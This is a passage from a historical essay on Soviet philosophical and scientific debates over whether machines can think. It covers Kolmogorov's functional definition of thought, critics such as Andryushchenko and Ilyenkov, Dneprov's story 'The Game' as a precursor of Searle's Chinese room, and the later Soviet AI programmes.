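He exempted one Soviet researcher, Zaripov, from this criticism. Zaripov's *An algorithmic description of a process of musical composition* (1960), published in the Academy's journal *Doklady*, had presented a method of machine composition. Sobolev, one of the defenders of cybernetics in 1955, had submitted the paper.

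Kolmogorov complained that such machines reproduced only the outward features of music. He argued that machine composition would stay superficial until scientists understood how beings that want music differ from beings that do not. This is in tension with his own definition of thought, which also relies on outward behaviour. But the song machine fails by that standard too, because it does only one narrow thing and does it badly. A conversation about science or literature can turn in any direction, and a system that handled every turn would have to do much more than repeat fragments.

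He had similar doubts about other parts of the field. Cyberneticists had studied conditioned reflexes, such as a dog's salivation at the sound of a bell, at one extreme and formal logic at the other, but had hardly touched the enormous range of mental activity in between. He thought faultless machine translation was perhaps possible only to and from Latin, because Latin has complete and unambiguous rules of grammar, while the known rules of living languages were apparently still insufficient. He also described a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who wanted engineering and mathematics faculties to take over medical education because the theory of automatic control describes the body's cycles. Kolmogorov replied that anyone who wanted to contribute to medicine should first master what doctors already knew.

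He did suggest a more modest project, a machine to help mathematicians with the early, unclear stage of their work. It might complete a half-formed formula or reconstruct a multidimensional figure from rough sketches. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build one.

### The letter to Berg

Kolmogorov ended the lecture by discussing people's fear of being understood completely. He said many people found it repulsive that someone might one day "encode" a person and send the code by telegraph. He saw nothing degrading in this, and thought people should take pleasure in being able to create such complex things when not long ago they had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible. The magazine *Tekhnika–molodezhi* (Technology for Youth), for which Rychkova had written her account, used "Materialism is wonderful!" as a subheading.

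The account caused enough unease before it appeared that Berg sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Pospelov and Fet published Kolmogorov's reply in a 2001 collection. The content of Berg's letter is unknown, so it is unclear whether he objected himself or passed on someone else's concern. The reply is undated, but Kolmogorov wrote that he had "now" formulated the theses for the magazine, which points to late August or September 1961.

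He copied out all five theses and took responsibility for them. He wrote that the unease came from what he had actually said, not from faults in Rychkova's version. The magazine's editors had vulgarised a few details, but he found nothing "criminal" in the text. He intended to defend the theses in a more serious publication, but that would take time, and he saw no harm in letting the popular account come out first. He added that his ideas were not new and that many Soviet colleagues shared them.

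Kolmogorov then said that the editors would listen to Mstislav Keldysh, by then president of the Academy, if Keldysh found it completely unacceptable to publish the popular account first. Kolmogorov said he could not understand the reasons for such an objection. Keldysh had rejected comparisons between computers and the brain in 1952. Whatever Keldysh thought in 1961, the account appeared in that year's October and November issues. In 1962 Kolmogorov put his view more directly in the weekly *Nedelya*, under the title "Artificial Intelligent Beings Are Possible".

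Kolmogorov also sent a copy of the reply to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the Council, with a short note. He had begun to wonder whether it had been wise to include the fourth thesis, that real successes were more modest than popular accounts claimed, in that particular letter, and he hoped for Berg's "wisdom". He expressed no such regret about artificial thinking beings. He may have worried that opponents of cybernetics would use the fourth thesis against the whole field, or that Berg, who was promoting cybernetics to the government, would not welcome the admission. In the note, he explained only that he had been writing for fellow cyberneticists, as part of an internal discussion, and that he had thought the point through carefully.

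### The conversation test and language models

Language models of 2025 and 2026 can discuss science and literature sensibly, and some have proved new mathematical theorems, so they think according to the functional definition Kolmogorov gave as an example. They run on digital hardware, as he expected. Like the song machine, they produce their output piece by piece from what came before, but they do not need an exact match in a stored text and can respond sensibly to new questions. Their success is strong evidence against the claim that only living nerve cells can perform this function. It does not establish that thinking consists only of performing the function, which Berg denied, or that the models feel or want anything. Kolmogorov asked about emotions separately, and a system that can explain why a poem is sad need not feel sad.

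## Philosophers, magazines and fiction on the thinking machine

Soviet philosophers were already arguing about thinking machines when Kolmogorov gave his lecture. In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko wrote in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences) that machines cannot think, and that for a dialectical materialist the matter is not open to debate. Three readers disagreed, and in 1960 the journal printed their letter with her reply. An American translation of both came out in March 1961.

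In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, the critics Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) first dealt with the usual charges of idealism and mechanicism. An idealist holds that consciousness comes before matter. They saw no idealism in saying that a machine thinks, since this ascribes thought to a material object. They also rejected the charge of mechanicism. They argued that life arose from non-living matter as its organisation became more complex, and that a chemist who tries to create life does not reduce it to chemistry. They asked why consciousness in a machine should be different.

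This answers the labels well, but opponents of thinking machines also had real arguments. In *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, Kirtchik (2023) finds two of these repeated in countless Soviet writings: that machines cannot create, and that thought is a product of social life. Orthodox philosophers used both arguments, and so did many enthusiasts for cybernetics.

### Rearranging and creating

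According to the argument from creativity, a computer applies rules to data, so its output contains only what was already present in them, in some arrangement. A person who creates something produces a concept or an image that did not exist before. If thinking includes creating, computers do not think, and greater speed would not change this because it only lets them rearrange existing material more quickly.

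The claim that the output contains nothing new is doubtful. Every theorem of geometry is in some sense already present in the axioms, yet a mathematician who finds and proves a new one has created something. If some rearrangements count as creation, anyone who raises the objection has to explain why a machine could never produce one.

Andryushchenko's version is harder to answer because it concerns formulating problems rather than solving them. She wrote that a machine gathers only the information relevant to the problem it has to solve, while a person formulates new problems and applies to them knowledge gained from quite different ones. She added that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own.

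Borshchev and colleagues replied that this described the machines of their day, and sketched a different one. People would give it a general algorithm, artificial sense organs and a store of human knowledge written in a formal language. From these it would work out several programs for its behaviour, compare them by a general criterion, such as preserving its structure, and carry out the best. They proposed calling the choice of a program "setting a goal" and running the program "pursuing the goal".

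People would still supply the general criterion. But people do not choose all of their own criteria either. For example, they do not choose to find hunger unpleasant. The critics quoted Lenin's remark that human aims come from the objective world, although people imagine that their aims are independent of it.

Andryushchenko conceded part of the point in her answer. She agreed that machines that include an element of chance, such as the Perceptron, an early learning machine, can find a solution their designer did not foresee. After that she argued mainly from needs.

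### What a machine needs

Her example was a toy that learns to go round an obstacle. An animal avoids obstacles because hitting them hurts, but the toy does so because someone built it to, and they could equally well have built it to ram the obstacle for ever.

Andryushchenko traced needs to metabolism and held that a thing really needs something only if it falls apart without it. An organism dies and decays if it stops exchanging matter with its surroundings, whereas a computer is safest when nothing touches it. She considered imaginary devices from a popular book by L. Teplov, which crawl into the sun to charge their batteries and into the shade when the batteries are full. They seem hungry, but anyone could shut one away for years and it would start again unharmed.

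This is a clear account of need, and it explains why we hesitate to say that a thermostat wants a warm room, but it explains less about thought. Andryushchenko was sure that bees, which have a metabolism, do not think, so metabolism is not enough for thought. She regarded it as necessary because each higher form of activity, up to theoretical thinking, grew out of the organism's interaction with its environment. Her argument leaves the same gap as Berg's appeal to living nerve cells.

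She also used the bees to argue against judging by results. They build six-sided cells, which give the most room for the least wax, and she noted that mathematicians had solved this problem only in the nineteenth century. Marx had written that even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect has already built the structure in the mind. The same result can come from different processes. This is a good reason not to infer thought from one impressive performance, but it has less force against Kolmogorov's example of a system that can discuss science and literature, because a bee can do very little besides build cells.

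Borshchev and colleagues accepted the historical argument's premise that thought arose from life on Earth, but said that to conclude it can arise in no other way is the "geocentricity" that Engels had mocked. They saw nothing in dialectical materialism that ruled out a highly organised system that is conscious without being alive, and thought that people who were entering space should be prepared to meet one.

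Andryushchenko asked whether it could be chance that all known mental life belongs to organic matter. She added that not every increase in quantity produces a new quality, and that more valves only make a more complicated physical system. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that the critics were wrong. All known mental life is on Earth, so its connection with organic matter may reflect conditions here. And if only some increases in complexity produce a new quality, someone has to find out which ones do. She expected progress to come through organic chemistry. She also said she did not object to the idea of a machine with a quality "analogous" to consciousness, so the two sides were closer than their tone suggests.

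### Thought as social labour

The social argument, which Berg also used, does not depend on protein or metabolism. In its strongest form it has three steps:

1. People think with words, concepts and rules of reasoning that earlier generations produced together and each child has to learn.
2. A brain is therefore necessary for human thought but not sufficient. The thinker is a person acting in a society, not an organ in a skull.
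3. A computer is one of the things people make and use in this shared activity, and takes no part in it on its own account.

An isolated device therefore does not think, even if its circuits copy a brain exactly. A living brain grown and kept in a laboratory would not think either. Kirtchik connects this outlook with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose theory that children develop through social activity still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s.

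The unorthodox Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov developed the argument in 1966 with Aleksandr Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. They wrote that Western engineers and mathematicians had become entangled in the problem of "man and machine" because they did not know how to pose it. The three saw it as a problem about the relations between people, mediated by machines and the rest of material civilisation. A rough comparison is the value of a coin, which exists among people who trade and cannot be found by examining the metal.

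The social argument fits badly with the argument from creativity. If everyone thinks with concepts that earlier generations made, then people, like machines, work on material they were given, and the contrast between the human who creates and the machine that rearranges is weaker.

Ilyenkov also wrote a satire, "The Mystery of the Black Box", which he included in his 1968 book *On Idols and Ideals*. Its supreme artificial intelligence is called "Control System". Kirtchik reads the story as an argument that computer logic, which is binary and excludes contradiction, is incompatible with human thought, which advances through contradictions. This argument is weaker than the social one. A computer's circuits obey consistent rules, but the computer can still store two contradictory statements, and a program can look for a way to resolve the contradiction. Nerve cells presumably obey consistent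 physical laws too, and people still contradict themselves.

The social argument, like Berg's version of it, supports only the claim that machines living outside society cannot think. It does not rule out thinking machines in principle, since a later machine might have the place in society that the computers of the 1960s lacked. The engineers Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky, whose contribution Berg and colleagues printed in 1968, proposed a test based on this point. They would accept an artificial being as fully alive if it could spend its whole life among people, with equal rights, and work, think and rest as they do. They saw no sign that anyone could build such a being, but their test left the possibility open.

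S. Gansovsky tried to close this gap in the same collection. He argued that taking an intelligent robot apart would never resemble murder, because a machine cannot be a personality. In his view, a human personality is the result of four biographies: the evolution of the species, the growth of the body, the history of human culture, and the person's own social life. A machine that stored *War and Peace* could supply the next line of any passage, but readers care about Natasha Rostova's dreams only because they have lived through something similar. Giving the machine colleagues would not help, because to absorb human experience it would have to enjoy fresh air, hear the same sounds as people, have a family, and love and hate.

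Gansovsky then said that a biological robot with all of this would fall outside his subject. He thought any other machine would need a stable society of its own kind, which he called "for the present quite hypothetical". So even on his account, a machine with the right body and upbringing, or with a society of its own kind, might become a person. He was too pessimistic about what a machine without them could do. Language models can discuss Natasha's motives at length, though he could still reply that the novel means nothing to them.

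### "The Game"

Many people encountered the question of whether machines can think in popular magazines rather than philosophy journals. Anatoly Dneprov's story *The Game* appeared in the fifth issue of *Znanie–sila* (Knowledge Is Power) for 1961, several months before the magazine *Tekhnika–molodezhi* published the account of Kolmogorov's lecture. Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist who had served in military intelligence and also worked for a time as a department head at *Tekhnika–molodezhi*.

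In the story, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates of a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" in the Lenin Stadium in Moscow. On a Sunday morning they sit on the grass in teams, each person with a binary number. Zarubin gives binary numbers to a delegate at the northern stand, who passes those that begin with one to the right and those that begin with zero to the left. Others add their own number to what they receive and pass on the result. The narrator has to cut off everything after the first four digits.

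For hours the delegates turn their heads and call out ones and zeros. It is hot and dull, and nobody knows what the game is for. A student from Saratov gets dizzy and leaves before the end, so the narrator gives his numbers to the next person along.

The next day the congress discusses whether machines can think. Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they did in the stadium, and nobody does. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and they all laugh. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them they translated it into Russian as "the greatest goals are achieved through small but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator realises that the student from Saratov is to blame.

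The delegates had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian team was the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russians had the dictionary. Zarubin argues that if the people who made up this machine did not know what they were doing, it makes no sense to attribute thought to a device made of radio tubes and magnets, which cannot think at all.

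One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that a thought is the joint product of many neurons, and that nobody claims a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin answers that in that case the air above the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could grasp, something like Hegel's world mind. Golovin stops short and sits down.

Golovin should not have backed down, because Zarubin has made fun of his objection without answering it. If a whole could not think unless its parts did, brains could not think either. Dialectical materialism supports Golovin here, since it holds that new qualities appear at higher levels of organisation, and so does Kolmogorov. Zarubin closes by declaring that thinking is a higher form of the motion of living matter. That would exclude computers, but it is an assumption that the game did not test.

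Zarubin also wrongly attributes to Alan Turing the belief that one has to become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing had mentioned this in 1950 as the consequence of an extreme view, which he compared to solipsism and did not share.

Still, the game shows that a correct translation does not prove that anyone, or anything, understood the sentence. Kolmogorov could have accepted this without giving up his position. The people in the stadium applied a dictionary and some rules of grammar to a single sentence. As a system, they could not have discussed what the sentence meant or noticed that "ekkedt" is not a word. A crowd that could do these things would be a much stranger case, and it would be less obvious that we should laugh at Golovin.

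In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics raised the same objection as Golovin, that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that if the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

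Dneprov's version cannot be defended by Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules, because no delegate could do the work of 1,400 people in their head. Searle's argument is therefore stronger, although his critics did not accept this reply and said that a man who had memorised the rules might contain a second system that understood Chinese. Philosophers came across Dneprov's story only much later, after the Russian scholar A. L. Dobrokhotov described the plot in an interview without remembering the author, and Egor Smirnov recognised it.

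### The sides meet in print

Berg's two collections brought these disputes together. According to Kirtchik, the 1963 volume stated near its beginning, a few pages before Kolmogorov's lecture, that people create computers and that computers work strictly by the rules of mathematics and logic. The 1968 volume added several direct replies to Kolmogorov.

Kolman's reply was headed "Machine Cannot Live, and Mold Cannot Think!", after Kolmogorov's remark that an intelligent being might look like mould on a rock. Kolman agreed that only narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics would define machines so as to exclude reproduction, but he also objected to stretching definitions. Dogs and chairs both have four legs, he wrote, but that does not make them the same thing. He also quoted Kolmogorov's own statement, in an encyclopaedia article on cybernetics, that machines perform only auxiliary operations for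 purposes that people have set, and remarked that it was as valid as ever.

Kolman was less consistent about life. He accepted that a definition should rest on functions such as growth, reproduction and a self-regulated exchange of matter and energy, rather than on chemistry. He expected people to build devices that model these functions, perhaps quite soon, but denied that the devices would be alive. A device that really did grow, reproduce and regulate its own exchange with the environment would satisfy his definition, though he could have argued that modelling growth is different from growing. Surprisingly, he said that he did not dispute the assumption that people might one day describe feelings and character formally and reproduce them in machines. He asked only that everyone recognise it as a hypothesis.

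Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky attacked the vagueness of Kolmogorov's proposals. He had described how a mathematician thinks with words like "apparently" and "perhaps", and had said that an idea of the result comes from an unknown source. The engineers parodied this with a plan for a tablet that would replace all food. In their plan, one would apparently first have to settle the tablet's chemical composition, then somehow find a way to make it, and add the flavour from an unknown source. They then asked what to think of someone who proposed building a machine to manufacture the tablets. This is fair criticism of a research plan, and Kolmogorov had admitted that nobody knew how to build even his mathematician's assistant, but it does not refute his claim that thinking machines are possible in principle.

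The biologist K. Trincher tried to find a physical law that separates organisms from machines. He argued that machines wear out as they work, while living matter constantly repairs the damage that heat does to its structure. He concluded that metabolism contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in an isolated system cannot decrease, and that no machine could reproduce metabolism. In the same book, the French writer Albert Ducrocq reported that his electronic fox, a robot with five kinds of sensor, had organised its own circuits and developed conditioned reflexes. He thought that this also refuted the second law, but he concluded that machines can do what living things do.

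Both were mistaken about the physics. Organisms take in food and give off heat, and the fox ran on electricity, so each can become more orderly while total disorder increases. The more important part of Trincher's article is his concession that devices could imitate every function of an organism, including intellectual activity, except metabolism, and do so as accurately as anyone liked. This is enough to meet Kolmogorov's functional definition of thought.

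### A tool for thought and control

The opponents of thinking machines largely won the argument within the Soviet Union. According to Kirtchik, scientists, engineers and philosophers came to agree that the computer is a tool to think with rather than a thinker. They still adopted the label "artificial intelligence". The Academy created a scientific council on the subject in 1973, and Berg's Council on Cybernetics gained a section for it a year later. Berg joined the committee of an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi in 1975, alongside the American pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

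Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, headed both new bodies. In 1986, while asking the Academy to give the field its own council, he told its members that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". A year earlier, he had written that a computer chess tournament is really a contest between the programmers.

His namesake Dmitry Pospelov led the most influential research programme, "situational management". It dealt with systems such as seaports and cities, for which nobody can write down the complete model or the single quantity to maximise that linear programming requires. He wanted computers to work with descriptions closer to ordinary speech, in which a thing can be "very far", "quite far" or "neither far nor close". With the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin he criticised the General Problem Solver, an American program that searched for a solution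 as if through a maze, choosing at each step among given options, because people facing a real problem usually have to work out first what the options are. The two men used this observation to design a better machine, whereas Andryushchenko had used much the same one to argue that machines do not think.

This idea of artificial intelligence excluded some successful work. Kaissa, a Soviet program that became world computer chess champion, did not count because it searched through combinations of moves instead of imitating human players. Former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik tried to program a master's way of thinking, which fitted the definition much better, but he never produced a competitive program. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose statistical theory of learning later became internationally known, also remained outside the official bodies.

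Kirtchik concludes that Soviet researchers treated artificial intelligence mainly as a means of controlling systems too complex for people to manage unaided. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov piloted the "Granite" project, which aimed to join the separate computer systems of Soviet industry into one network and to coordinate the planning bodies above them. This was much like what Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov had proposed in 1961.
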